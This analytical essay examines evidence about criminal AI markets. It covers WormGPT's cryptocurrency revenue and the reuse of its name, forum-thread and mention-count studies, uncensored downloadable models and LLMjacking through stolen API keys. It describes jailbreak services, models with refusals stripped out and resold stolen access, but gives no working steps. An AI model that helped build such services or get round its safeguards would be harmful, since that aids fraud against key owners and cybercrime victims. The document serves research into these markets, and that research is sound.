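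The sellers' websites were no better than the forum listings as a sign of activity. The sites for XXXGPT, WormGPT and BLACKHATGPT were still online in June 2024, although the last two sellers had taken the team's money without providing access. A service's name can also stay in use long after anyone has checked the product. Rapid7 (2026) called FraudGPT "a staple of the underground economy" nearly three years after it first appeared, but Lin and colleagues had paid for it and received nothing.

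A listing needs an end date as well as a posting date. The best evidence for the end date is the last day the service answered a researcher's request. If that isn't available, a recent reply from the seller is better evidence than the page still being online, although it only confirms that someone is still trying to sell.

### The ethics of buying from criminals

Test purchases involve deceiving people who may be committing crimes and giving them money. Lin and colleagues obtained approval from their university's institutional review board, the committee that reviews research involving people, and worked with the board's legal adviser to draw up rules for conversations and payments. Researchers had to request a free copy every time, could not buy a service once they had received a free copy, and could not try to identify the seller. The team also followed the Menlo Report, a set of ethical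 principles for computer security research, and guidance on police sting operations. The team argued that the benefits to society far outweighed a small additional risk of harm.

These rules limited what the team could learn from its purchases. A seller who provides a free copy has shown that the product exists, but not that paying customers receive it, and may take more care over a sample meant to attract a good review. Asking for free copies and technical details may also make a researcher look less like an ordinary customer. The team did not buy a service after receiving a free copy of it, so it could not compare the free and paid versions.

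Paying each service once also can't show whether a seller delivers reliably over time. Thomas and colleagues tested this by reordering from their Twitter merchants. Paying repeatedly for the eight AI subscriptions would have cost about $860 a month at their asking prices, with about two-thirds of that going to the five services that Lin and colleagues failed to obtain.

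## WormGPT: payment records and a name reused by many sellers

Cryptocurrency payments leave a public record of the amount and date, whether or not the seller delivers. Lin and colleagues used such records to estimate the revenue of WormGPT, one of the services they had paid for without receiving access. They published no revenue estimate for any other service, and the dollar total for WormGPT appears to be wrong.

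According to *Dark AI tools*, an investigation by the security company Outpost24, a seller called Last launched WormGPT on Hack Forums on 28 June 2023. The service ran on GPT-J, a free model released in 2021. Last stopped selling it on 8 or 9 August, just after Krebs on Security (2023) published an interview with the programmer behind the account.

### Checking the revenue figure

Lin and colleagues used block explorers, websites that display the public ledgers, to look up one Bitcoin address and one Ethereum address that belonged to WormGPT. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the Bitcoin address received 27 payments and the Ethereum address received 57. The team reported total revenue of $28,325, or about $9,442 a month.

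Lin and colleagues published only the total number of coins, not the individual payments, but the total is enough for a rough check. The table compares their figures with market prices at the start of August, from StatMuse's *bitcoin price monthly 2023* and Official Data's *Ethereum Price in 2023*.

| | Bitcoin | Ether |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 27 | 57 |
| Coins received | 0.24141306 | 2.4115588 |
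| Reported value | $26,783 | $1,542 |
| Price per coin that this implies | $110,942 | $639 |
| Market price, 1 August 2023 | $29,231 | $1,872 |
| Value at the market price | $7,057 | $4,514 |

Bitcoin never rose above $44,706 in 2023, so the reported value is too high to be correct. The ether figure is too low, at about a third of the market price.

Both reported values look like the price of a single coin. On 13 October 2023, the day after Lin and colleagues finished their search for listings, the cryptocurrency news site Forkast gave prices of $26,745 for one bitcoin and $1,543 for one ether. The reported bitcoin value would also roughly fit mid-September, but ether then cost about $1,600, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023). The team seems to have looked up both prices in October and forgotten to multiply them by the number of coins. Lin and colleagues repeated the total of $28,000 in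 their conference slides in August 2024.

Multiplying the coins by the October prices gives about $10,200, but the correct calculation would use the price on the day of each payment. From July to September, bitcoin traded between about $24,900 and $31,800, and ether mostly between about $1,600 and $1,900, so the payments were worth roughly $10,000 to $12,000 when customers made them. The published total is therefore two to three times too high.

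The monthly average is more accurate, because a second problem partly cancels the first. Lin and colleagues divided their total by three months, although the payments covered only 55 days. The corrected revenue is about $5,500 to $6,500 per 30 days.

At the October prices, the average payment was $121, close to the advertised price of €109 a month (about $120 at $1.10 to the euro). This match is probably a coincidence rather than confirmation of the correction. At the August prices, the average bitcoin payment was $261 and the average ether payment was $79, so neither group was close to €109.

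The team's own check is a better argument for the correction. Lin and colleagues said they had compared the payments with the advertised prices and found that they matched. If the reported dollar values were right, the average bitcoin payment would have been $992 and the average ether payment $27, which is less than half the lowest advertised price, the €60 a month in BestHub's *WormGPT*.

Even the corrected totals are not enough to determine how many subscriptions WormGPT sold. Last charged €100 for a month, €550 for a year and €5,000 for a private installation. Eight yearly and 19 monthly subscriptions would have brought in about $6,930, close to the $7,057 that the bitcoin address received. One private installation and 26 payments of €60 would have brought in about $7,220. Only the first combination necessarily includes customers who expected a year of service. Anyone with the address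 could distinguish between the two by looking up the individual payments.

### What the two addresses could miss

The programmer told Krebs on Security in early August that roughly 200 customers had paid. If each had paid €100, revenue would have been about $22,000, around twice what the two addresses received. The corrected revenue works out at only $50 to $60 per customer, so either the programmer exaggerated, or many customers paid less or paid elsewhere. This discrepancy doesn't appear with the published revenue of $28,325, which works out at $142 per customer, a little more than a month's subscription.

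Some evidence suggests that customers also paid to other addresses. The first payment to the two addresses came 22 days after WormGPT went on sale, and someone had probably bought it by then. Sellers can also create as many addresses as they like. BTCPay Server, the software behind one WormGPT payment page, normally creates a new Bitcoin address for every invoice, so a researcher who found one customer's address would miss payments from the others.

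Researchers can sometimes find the other addresses by watching how the seller spends the money. A Bitcoin transaction can combine coins from several addresses, and it needs a valid signature for each of them. If two addresses fund the same transaction, one person probably controls both. The method fails if the seller never combines the coins, and it can wrongly link strangers if a shared service combines theirs. It doesn't work for ordinary Ethereum payments, which have only one sender. Lin and colleagues don't report using this method.

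Other errors would make revenue look too high. A seller moving his own money into an address, or a buyer paying for the whole business, would create an incoming payment that looks the same as a customer's. On 15 July, Last wrote that WormGPT's developer was thinking of buying the whole project, and Outpost24 considered it a realistic possibility that he did. If the developer paid into one of the two addresses, the total includes money that did not come from customers.

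Refunds would also reduce revenue, but a count of incoming payments leaves them out. Some customers had good reason to want one. Outpost24 found forum posts suggesting that people had bought yearly and lifetime licences for that summer's AI tools, none of which worked for more than a month and a half. Someone who paid €550 for a year of WormGPT on the first day got at most 41 days, which works out to about €13 a day instead of €1.50. A refund would appear on the ledger as an outgoing payment, though the seller could send it from a different address.

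Payments also continued until 12 September, although Last had stopped sales on 8 August, so 35 of the 55 days fall after the service closed. The published totals don't show how many payments arrived in those 35 days. Some may have come from buyers who found an abandoned payment page and received nothing. The 84 payments may include Lin and colleagues' own failed purchase, in which case their revenue estimate includes their own money.

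Payments are also a poor guide to the number of users. On 21 July a customer publicly posted the address of the interface that WormGPT used to answer requests. The interface had no password or other check, so anyone who saw the post could use the service for free.

Sellers' totals may not refer to the product they are advertising. The seller of FraudGPT claimed more than 3,000 successful users in Telegram advertisements, but had also claimed over 3,000 confirmed sales since 2019 on several darknet markets. The two figures may well be the same number, in which case most of those customers had bought something other than AI access.

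Outpost24 concluded that these tools had shown "remarkable profitability" based on asking prices, new sellers and an offer to buy the project. The payment records, however, suggest a much smaller business. The programmer told Krebs that he had done only 30% to 35% of the work on WormGPT, so he may have had to share the earnings.

### One name, several sellers

The two addresses may not have belonged to Last. By mid-July 2023, a second seller, Darkstux, who was probably WormGPT's developer, was offering the tool through another Telegram channel and a website. On 21 July, Last told his subscribers that he had no website and only two official forum threads, and that everyone else was "resellers or scammers". Yet in the interview with Krebs less than three weeks later, the programmer mentioned using WormGPT to fix problems on "our website".

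Lin and colleagues cite two WormGPT sites. The web address of one closely resembles an alias that Outpost24 lists for Last. The other is a payment page titled "Wormgpt v4 is here!" They don't say which site, if either, supplied the two cryptocurrency addresses, so the payments could have gone to Last, Darkstux or someone merely using the name.

Last blamed the closure on media attention. SOCRadar, a security company, counted more than a hundred outlets that had covered WormGPT. The coverage made the name valuable to other sellers, who could use it without any connection to the original software. Fake Telegram channels were already selling access to AI tools that they never delivered.

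In 2025 the security company Cato Networks traced newer chatbots sold as WormGPT to two mainstream models, Grok and Mixtral. These were jailbreak services, whereas Last had sold access to a modified copy of GPT-J. In the same year Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a product called WormGPT 4. The payment page that Lin and colleagues cited had already used "v4" by June 2024, so a shared name and version number do not establish that two listings offer the same product.

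It is also unclear which WormGPT some reviews describe. ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* quotes a warning that WormGPT was "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT" and equally restrictive. The original WormGPT was reportedly built on GPT-J, which is not a version of ChatGPT, so the reviewer may have guessed wrongly about the original service or bought a different one.

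The name was still in use in 2026, when Rapid7 included a WormGPT price list in its survey of criminal AI services. That year someone posted what they claimed was the user database of a WormGPT site, stolen in February. SOCRadar reported that it supposedly contained records of more than 19,000 users, including their email addresses, subscriptions and payment-related data. The site has the same web address as the one Outpost24 saw advertising WormGPT in July 2023, but an address can change owners, so this doesn't prove that Darkstux was still running it.

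Zimmermann reports in *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* that the operators have not confirmed the leak, although the sample seemed consistent with real user records. A genuine database could be more informative than the two wallets, because it might link each payment to a customer and a subscription. But the 19,000 records may include users who never paid. Rankiteo's *WormGPT*, a summary of the alleged breach, gives prices of $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. Revenue would be $950,000 if all 19,000 users had paid for one month, but $9,500 if only 1% had. Researchers would need the payment fields to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

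### Comparing the same product over time

Suppose a researcher searches old and new advertisements for "WormGPT" and plots the prices. The result depends heavily on which advertisements the search finds.

| Date | Seller or source | One month | Longer access |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Last | €100 | €550 for a year |
| July 2023 | Darkstux | $90 | $850 for a year |
| 2023 | Price reported by BestHub | €60 | Not given |
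| 2023 | Price recorded by Lin and colleagues | €109 | Not given |
| 2026 | Site in the alleged breach | $50 | $220 for life |

The price falls by about 55% by 2026 if the series begins with Last's monthly price, and by about 24% if it begins with the €60 price. A researcher who relied on the Krebs article would start at €500, because the article describes licences costing between €500 and €5,000 and doesn't mention the monthly plan. None of these figures measures how the price of a particular service changed, because the service in 2026 may have had a different operator and model.

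Economists who measure inflation face the same problem when shops replace old products with new ones. One remedy is a matched-product comparison, which uses only products on sale in both periods. For each one, the researcher divides the new price by the old price to get a ratio, r. The price index is the geometric mean of these ratios:

I = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

where n is the number of matched products. An index of 1.10 means that prices rose by 10%.

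For example, suppose two AI services cost $100 and $60 a month in January. By June they cost $110 and $66, and a third seller has started offering a service for $20. The average asking price has fallen 18%, from $80 to about $65, but only because the cheap new service entered the market. Both of the original services cost 10% more than in January, so the matched index is 1.10.

For AI services, a match should require the same seller, subscription length, usage limit and underlying model, plus evidence that the seller delivers. By this standard, the table contains no matches, because no seller appears at two dates. This problem is probably common. If most services last only a few months, a monthly index might have some matches, while a yearly one would have almost none. The services that survive long enough to be matched may also be unusually reliable or unusually expensive.

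A matched index also leaves out price changes that happen when sellers rename their services. If someone closes a $100 service and reopens it under a new name at $50, the index doesn't change. To count the price cut, the researcher would have to recognise that the two services were the same, which the seller may be trying to hide.

The product can change even when the name, seller and price stay the same. By August 2023 WormGPT was blocking requests about ransomware, financial crime and several other subjects, and its programmer said he was working on blocking a type of email fraud too. He also claimed the model had become five or six times better since its release. A customer who wanted help with ransomware was getting less for the same €100, while one who wanted ordinary code may have been getting more. To detect such changes, researchers would need to repeat the same test requests at each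 date, and the results would still not give a single measure of quality.

When an old product and its replacement are on sale at the same time, statisticians can sometimes link them by treating the difference in price as a difference in quality. This works only if buyers can judge quality, which they often can't in this market. Last and Darkstux were both selling WormGPT in July 2023, possibly with the same software behind it. Darkstux charged about 18% less than Last for a monthly plan but about 40% more for a yearly one, so his version would count as worse by the monthly price and better by the yearly price.

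## Forum threads and free downloads: measuring demand without sales

Few illicit AI services last long enough for researchers to compare their prices from year to year, and fewer still leave payment records. Some researchers have therefore looked for other signs of demand, such as how often forum members ask for a product or how often people download a free one. Both are easy to count, but estimating how many users or crimes they represent is much harder.

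### Searching the Cambridge archive

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". If a term appeared in a post, they took the whole thread, and if it appeared in a board's name, they took every thread on that board. The search returned 808,526 threads. They then dropped threads started before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

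A broad keyword search misses little but brings in a lot of irrelevant material. Words such as "model" and "prompt" turn up in threads about phones and command lines. About 88% of the matching threads were older than ChatGPT. Even spread over 20 years, those threads would average about 35,500 a year, compared with about 31,500 a year afterwards. Anyone measuring interest in AI by the raw number of matches would conclude that it fell after ChatGPT came out.

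Hughes and colleagues sorted the threads with a topic model, a program that groups similar texts without a predefined list of subjects. The program turned each thread into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for threads on similar subjects, and looked for clusters of at least ten threads. It found 122 topics and put the remaining threads in a leftover group. The researchers then picked out 11 topics about AI, including the resale of OpenAI credit and a combined topic for WormGPT and jailbreaks.

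One check on the model used six boards on one site that were devoted to AI. Nearly all the threads there should have been assigned to AI topics, but the model put 43.7% of them in the leftover group. If it misses the same share of AI threads elsewhere, the real number of AI threads is at least 1.8 times the number assigned to AI topics.

A constant loss would not affect trends, but this one probably varies, because a new subject often starts with too few threads to form a topic. Suppose members start 100 threads about jailbreaks every month, and the share of them that lands in the leftover group rises from 40% to 60% as members move on to new methods. The topic would shrink from 60 threads to 40, and a chart would show interest falling by a third even though interest had not changed.

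Hughes and colleagues therefore also read threads themselves and recorded the themes they found, a method social scientists call coding. They read 300 threads chosen at random across forums and dates, 300 spread across the topics, and 2,603 selected by an AI classifier. One of the researchers read more than 20,000 other discussions.

About 80% of the classifier's selections were relevant, but its finer labels, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, were almost always wrong. The researchers had tried it on 100 threads beforehand and found the results acceptable, but that trial was too small to test the two labels they cared about most. The classifier eventually gave those labels to only 350 of the 97,895 threads, so a random sample of 100 would usually contain one such thread or none.

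The classifier also favoured long discussions of programming with AI. Hughes and colleagues warned that its selection alone would have been "wholly misleading", because it left out far more common uses. The classifier supplied 81% of the threads they coded, so the combined sample is unsuitable for estimating how common a theme is. The 300 random threads are suitable for that, but a theme present in 1% of all threads (nearly 1,000 threads) would still have about a 5% chance of appearing in none of the 300.

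### What forum members asked for

Hughes and colleagues use the term "Dark AI" for chatbots that sellers advertise for crime. Most forum discussion of them consisted of requests for free access, speculation about the future of hacking, and complaints that the chatbots could not write working code without expert help. Some members excitedly posted conversations in which a chatbot had discussed something illegal, usually in very general terms. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned hacking or built a working tool with one.

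Forum searches found fewer than 25 threads about WormGPT at any time, despite extensive media coverage, and some of those may concern unrelated products with the same name. ChatGPT had more threads than any other product in the searches.

The requests for free access show that people were curious, but posting one takes little effort, and one person can post it on several forums. People who get a free copy also stop asking for one, so a drop in requests might mean that more people are using the product.

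A falling number of threads is ambiguous in the same way. Discussion of Dark AI declined from early 2024, and Hughes and colleagues see little practical value in the products. Discussion of writing web articles with AI also declined, but they think this may be a sign of success, because members had shared their methods until these worked well and then had less to discuss. Both interpretations are plausible, but they rest on what the posts contained, since the thread counts alone look much the same.

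Hughes and colleagues also treat the lack of guides and add-ons for Dark AI as evidence that it doesn't work. Forum members openly trade methods in areas where AI does help people make money, such as mass-produced web pages and romance fraud, so they should do the same for Dark AI if it worked. This argument is good for tools that many people find useful, but weaker for a small group with reason to keep quiet. The researchers acknowledge that successful users may have little incentive to post. A study by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette offers some support for their conclusion. It analysed 160 threads that security companies had collected and also found very little successful use of custom criminal chatbots.

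The evidence of demand is stronger for resold access to ordinary models, since many forum members were looking for a way around usage limits. Threads about reselling OpenAI credit became more common a few months after the first wave of discussion about ChatGPT. Replies to a particular listing are less reliable evidence. The security company Sophos found that two new sellers of AI access quickly attracted interest and endorsements, but sellers can get endorsements by giving away free copies.

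### The first half of 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their sample to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. The extra 77,395 threads average about 11,000 per additional month, compared with about 2,600 a month before. The fourfold difference may reflect rising interest, new forums in the archive, or more copies of old threads, and the researchers don't present it as growth.

The main change they describe is that forum members began using Anthropic's Claude for programming on a large scale. Most of this was ordinary code for illegal businesses, and beginners still complained that they could get nothing useful without expertise. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate, and since late 2024 members had found that a working method usually lasted a few days or a week.

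Scams, generally fake resale of Claude access, also increased noticeably. This suggests real demand, because scammers tend to go where they expect buyers. The increase also means that listing counts probably overstate the supply of Claude access by more than they did in 2025.

These findings are less certain than the earlier ones. The classifier had selected 548 (95%) of the 575 threads the researchers read for this period. Its instructions were to look for discussions of programming with AI, so it's not surprising that the sample was full of them. But the number of threads that mention Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, and that count does not depend on the classifier.

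### Mention counts from security companies

Security companies also count mentions. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a study in which one of these companies, Bitsight, examined thousands of posts on 16 underground forums. From February to August 2026, mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol rose 67%. Agents are AI systems that can take actions such as running commands. Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system will read, and the protocol is a standard way of connecting models to other software. Ordinary programmers use all three terms, so a mention may not involve a crime or anything for sale.

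A percentage also doesn't show the size of the change, since a rise from 30 posts to 50 and a rise from 3,000 to 5,000 are both 67%. If the total number of posts on the forums also rose 67% from February to August, agents took up the same share of the discussion as before.

Bitsight compared AI with other subjects on the same forums, which is better than reporting the 67% alone. Mentions of phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords, fell 8.5%, and mentions of ransomware fell 49%. The table shows how much the result depends on the subject used for comparison. For example, mentions of branded criminal chatbots such as WormGPT fell 8.7% but rose 79% relative to mentions of ransomware (0.913 / 0.51 − 1).

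| Subject | Change in mentions | Relative to phishing | Relative to ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, prompt injection and the protocol | +67% | +83% | +227% |
| All AI discussion | +45% | +58% | +184% |
| Branded criminal chatbots | −8.7% | −0.2% | +79% |

Phishing is probably a better comparison than ransomware, because Bitsight's researchers think police takedowns and moves to closed channels explain part of the fall in ransomware mentions. Measured against phishing, interest in branded chatbots hardly changed. This is the study's most relevant figure for the market in jailbreak services and uncensored models, and it is consistent with what Hughes and colleagues found, but the article gives more prominence to the 67% rise.

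*AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the security company Flashpoint tracked more than 22 million illicit discussions "involving criminal AI toolkits". That is about 125 times the number of threads in the whole Cambridge sample, and many of the Cambridge threads had nothing to do with criminal AI.

The companies and the academics are probably counting different things. Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* reports that Flashpoint tracked over 1.5 billion illicit discussions for its previous report, about 15 times the number of posts in the Cambridge archive. At that scale, a "discussion" may well be a single chat message. In the stolen-card channels of 2006, about 70% of messages were repeats, so a similar count today could include the same advertisement thousands of times. The total also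 depends on what qualifies as a toolkit. Rapid7 describes a mixture of jailbreak wrappers, Telegram bots, prompt packs and stolen accounts rather than a single product category.

Both companies sell threat intelligence, and large, rising numbers help them sell it. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon, and that they generally keep their data private. Bitsight's *State of the Underground* (2026), a slide presentation, calls a fall in data breaches "a decline worth questioning" and advises against easing controls. Reported increases deserve as much scrutiny as declines. Academics also benefit from striking results, but other researchers can license the Cambridge archive and check the results.

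The companies' best argument is that they can collect more data. Bitsight collects over 50 million records a month and has access to invite-only areas. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* describes a year of research that covered Telegram channels and direct messages as well as forums. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and they acknowledge that larger or more secretive groups may behave differently. If Herley and Florêncio were right that the most serious criminals trade in private, data from open forums gives too much weight to newcomers and cheats.

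This access is most valuable for finding particular products. On a restricted forum, Bitsight found an advertisement for a hacking tool that runs on stolen AI keys, which an archive of open forums would probably have missed. Even with access, Bitsight could not verify the seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Stevens likewise calls early jailbreak posts largely noisy and unverified.

Wider access does less to make trends reliable, because the channels keep changing. Gibson (2026), in *Darknet forums fragment as observed breach activity rises*, describes revivals of one closed forum competing with clones, and Russian-speaking communities struggling to replace two others. A company that follows its targets to three new forums may count the same advertisement three times, while one that keeps to its original list will record a decline. To interpret either result, a reader needs to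 know which channels the company was watching at each date.

### When the substitute is free

For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues collected only 32 forum listings but found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Anyone can download these models for free.

The listings certainly undercount the services, because the forum search used model names and sellers often hide which model they are using. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service, renamed its two downloadable models "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)", so a search for the original names would not have found them.

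Forum posts also direct people to free alternatives. The 12 listings that offered instructions instead of a service were for people who wanted an alternative to paying for WormGPT or something similar. One member posted a script for a home-made "DarkGPT" that could use any of four free models. Some sellers have also acknowledged that there are free alternatives to their own products. Hughes and colleagues quote the apparent developers of one criminal chatbot, who called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said that anyone could use the same underlying model, GPT-J.

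When a free substitute is available, sales can fall even if use does not. In a hypothetical market, 1,000 people use uncensored models, and 200 of them pay $50 a month. A forum member then posts good instructions for running a free model at home, and 150 of the paying customers switch. Revenue falls from $10,000 a month to $2,500, and some sellers take down their listings. A researcher with a perfect record of listings and sales would see the market shrink by three-quarters, although the number of users had not changed. If the instructions also attracted people who had never been willing to pay, use would have grown.

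Hughes and colleagues report that the free models people ran at home were slower and generally much less capable than mainstream models, and needed powerful hardware, which helps to explain why anyone still paid. However, Bitsight found that mentions of GLM and DeepSeek, two families of downloadable models, climbed sharply in 2026. Pogorelec reports that skilled forum members were running such models on rented servers, where no AI company could check their requests or ban their accounts. Some removed the models' refusals on their own. If the most skilled users leave the paid market first, listings will increasingly reflect the needs of people who can't set up a model themselves.

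Many criminals may not need an uncensored model. Most of the useful applications that Hughes and colleagues found were ordinary tasks, such as fixing code or designing a website, which a mainstream model will do without a jailbreak. This kind of use does not appear in listings for illicit services.

Free substitutes also make prices harder to interpret. Hughes and colleagues suggest that researchers could track what sellers charge for sexual images of real people that mainstream models refuse to make. If safeguards improve, these services should become harder to run and more expensive. But a new free model could push the price down even if mainstream safeguards were working.

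### Downloads, users and crimes

Download counts can capture demand from people who never pay. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads across all 11,598 models, which implies a total of about 179 million, and 25 of the models had more than a million. The ten most popular models account for nearly half of the total, led by Mistral-7B-v0.1 with almost 20 million.

The most popular models are mostly general-purpose ones. The top ten include three versions of Mistral 7B, three sizes of GPT-Neo, and GPT-J, and none has "uncensored" in its name. Lin and colleagues counted models as uncensored if they never had safeguards or if someone had removed them. They used a program to infer each model's status from its description and from the models and data it was built on. In a test with 55 harmful requests, the models classed as uncensored answered about 69% without an obvious refusal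 and the others answered 23%, so the two groups overlap somewhat in behaviour.

The number of models is inflated too. About three-quarters are compressed copies, which developers make so a model can run on cheaper hardware. Without them, the total falls from 11,598 to about 2,950.

The number of downloads can be higher or lower than the number of users. A download counter records requests for files, and one person can make many of them. A company whose automated tests fetch a model 20 times a day would add 7,300 downloads a year without adding a user. But one download can also serve thousands of people. Muah.AI had more than 14,000 active users, none of whom needed to download its models. Lin and colleagues also found copies of a third of the uncensored models on platforms other than the original site.

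Even a reliable count of users would not show how many paid. Lin and colleagues searched Muah.AI's Discord server and found 183 accounts that reported buying a membership at some point since September 2023. The cheapest membership cost $19.99 a month. If those 183 were the only customers and all held that membership in the same month, revenue for the month would be about $3,700. If all 14,000 active users did, it would be about $280,000.

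Most use of these models may also be harmless. Lin and colleagues examined 229 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used uncensored models. Most were general tools for people to run on their own computers, and only 14 had purposes the study classed as malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling that the study called "not safe for work", including one that imitates Hitler, and none was for hacking. Among the study's 52 web applications, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, while 37 offered this kind of role-play. Some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse, a serious harm, but different from the cybercrime that WormGPT's sellers advertised.

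GPT-J, the free model behind the original WormGPT, had about 5.9 million downloads, while the two known WormGPT addresses received 84 payments. If one download in 10,000 came from someone who wanted a free version of WormGPT, that would be about 590 downloads, seven times the number of payments, but at one in a million it would be about six. The download total is consistent with either rate, and Lin and colleagues' data don't show what people did with the model afterwards.

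## Stolen AI access: a $60 subscription and a million-dollar bill

Some of the cheap AI access that forum members look for uses stolen keys. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which two of the company's security teams released on 2 November, describes this trade. LLMjacking means using someone else's paid AI access through stolen keys or cloud accounts, so the owner gets the bill. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) dates the practice to May 2024 and compares it to criminals' use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

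The report draws on cases from Mandiant, one of the two teams, which investigates break-ins for other companies. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and the total at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off access. The victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies. As Sugue noted, the cases involved several cloud and AI providers, so the victims were not all Google customers.

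Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Google saw some criminals specialise in breaking in while others ran "LLM mixers", its term for the gateways for pooled keys. One mixer, Jet Night, advertised an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. Heaton (2026), in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*, describes an attacker who used stolen keys to supply Jet Night and made more than 500,000 calls (automated requests to a model) in under eight hours. One victim received a bill of nearly $1 million.

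A million dollars would pay for about 16,700 months of Jet Night, but that doesn't mean Jet Night had nearly that many customers or earned close to $1 million.

### Three values for the same calls

The value of stolen calls can mean what the reseller's customers pay, what the provider charges the victim, or what the provider spends to serve them. These amounts can differ greatly.

Suppose a reseller of stolen access has 100 customers who pay $60 each, and their calls in one month add $200,000 to the victim's bill at official prices. The reseller takes in $6,000, or 3% of that bill. The provider spends $70,000 on the computing, so it makes $130,000 from the theft if the victim pays in full and loses $70,000 if it cancels the bill.

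The $200,000 also doesn't measure what the reseller's customers would have paid. On an unlimited plan an extra call costs them nothing, so they make many calls they would never buy at the official price. Franklin and colleagues' valuation of stolen cards, based on typical fraud losses, had a similar problem.

The provider's cost is the hardest of these values to find, because AI companies seldom publish what they spend to serve a call. A stolen call may cost a provider little more than electricity when it has spare computers, but when it is short of them, stolen calls slow down or displace paying customers, and the cost could approach the official price.

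It is hard to estimate Jet Night's revenue from the number of calls. If each customer made 100 calls during those eight hours, the 500,000 calls would have come from 5,000 customers, who would pay $300,000 a month in total. If customers were running AI agents that made 2,000 calls each, there would be only 250 customers, paying $15,000 a month in total. The victim's bill could be the same in both cases, so the number of customers would be enough to calculate the revenue but not the bill.

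The bill is also puzzlingly high for the number of calls. Nearly $1 million for a little over 500,000 calls is about $2 a call. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million words, a $2 call would involve 200,000 words, about the length of two novels. Programming agents sometimes send a model that much material at once, but it would be a very high average.

One possible explanation is that the bill covers more than those eight hours. Google described $1 million as a cumulative total and said that charges had passed $100,000 in a single day. If the eight hours cost $100,000, the average call cost about 20 cents, which is easier to believe. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов. Хакеры продавали безлимитный ИИ по $60*, puts the calls and the bill in the same headline, so readers will naturally assume that they cover the same period. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks'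 to hijack company AI usage* warns of $100,000 bills "in minutes". That would be roughly right if the whole million had built up in eight hours, because charges would reach $100,000 in 48 minutes, but badly wrong if they built up at $100,000 a day.

### What Jet Night's public pages add

Jet Night's asking price is useful mainly as a record of what one seller offered on one date. A customer saves nothing if their calls would cost $60 at official prices, and 99% if they would cost $6,000.

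In *LLMjacking*, David (2026) tells buyers to treat a price far below the provider's own as a red flag. This is good advice, but a low price doesn't prove that the access is stolen. Suppose an honest reseller has 100 customers on a $60 unlimited plan. If 90 of them use $20 worth of calls each and the other ten use $300 worth each, the reseller pays the provider $4,800 and collects $6,000. If the ten heavy users each use $1,000 worth, the cost rises to $11,800 and the plan loses money. Unlimited plans attract heavy users, so an honest reseller would struggle to keep one going. Some relays, however, have other cheap sources, such as shared accounts.

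The incident that Google linked to Jet Night is much stronger evidence than the price, but it shows only that stolen keys supplied some of the service at one time. Google is probably right that the business works only because someone else pays for the calls. Still, neither the incident nor the advertisement shows what share of calls ran on stolen keys.

Resellers also list the models they claim to offer, so repeated scrapes could show how quickly a new model reaches this trade. However, a reseller can list a model without having access to it. The delay may be very short, as Morin reports that attackers were targeting DeepSeek-V3 within days of its release.

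The most interesting public evidence is a series of outage notices. Heaton reports that Jet Night admitted outages on its public channel, and that Google thinks they happened when victims noticed the theft and revoked their keys. A seller has little reason to invent a failure, so these notices are more believable than a claim about customer numbers. The cause of the outages is less certain, because a spending limit, a software fault or an attack by a rival could also take the service down. Incident investigators know when their clients revoked keys, so they could check whether the notices regularly followed within minutes or hours.

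The number of outages would still be a poor measure of how many keys victims revoke. Suppose each key in a reseller's pool has a 20% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others, and the service goes down only when all of them fail. The service would then go down on 20% of days with one key, 0.8% with three, and about 0.03% with five. Fewer outage notices could therefore mean that the reseller has more stolen keys, even if victims are revoking them as fast as before.

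### Victims' bills as evidence

In March 2026 an attacker stole a key from METR, an AI safety research organisation, and used it for three weeks to access publicly available models (METR, 2026). The calls consumed credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* that this figure is a commercial value and not a direct loss. METR owed nothing for the calls, and the developer bore the cost of the computing. METR's account does not establish whether the attacker resold the access.

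The theft lasted so long partly because it looked like ordinary work. METR runs large tests of AI models, so its staff were accustomed to heavy usage and strange error messages. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests the developer was rejecting for exceeding usage limits. METR also could not set a spending limit on this key, and no invoice arrived to alert anyone.

Most other victims discover a theft from a large charge, and companies hire investigators such as Mandiant when something has gone badly wrong, so the known cases overrepresent large thefts. Thieves who took $200 a month from each of 1,000 careless owners would take $200,000 a month in total, but few of those owners would appear in an incident report.

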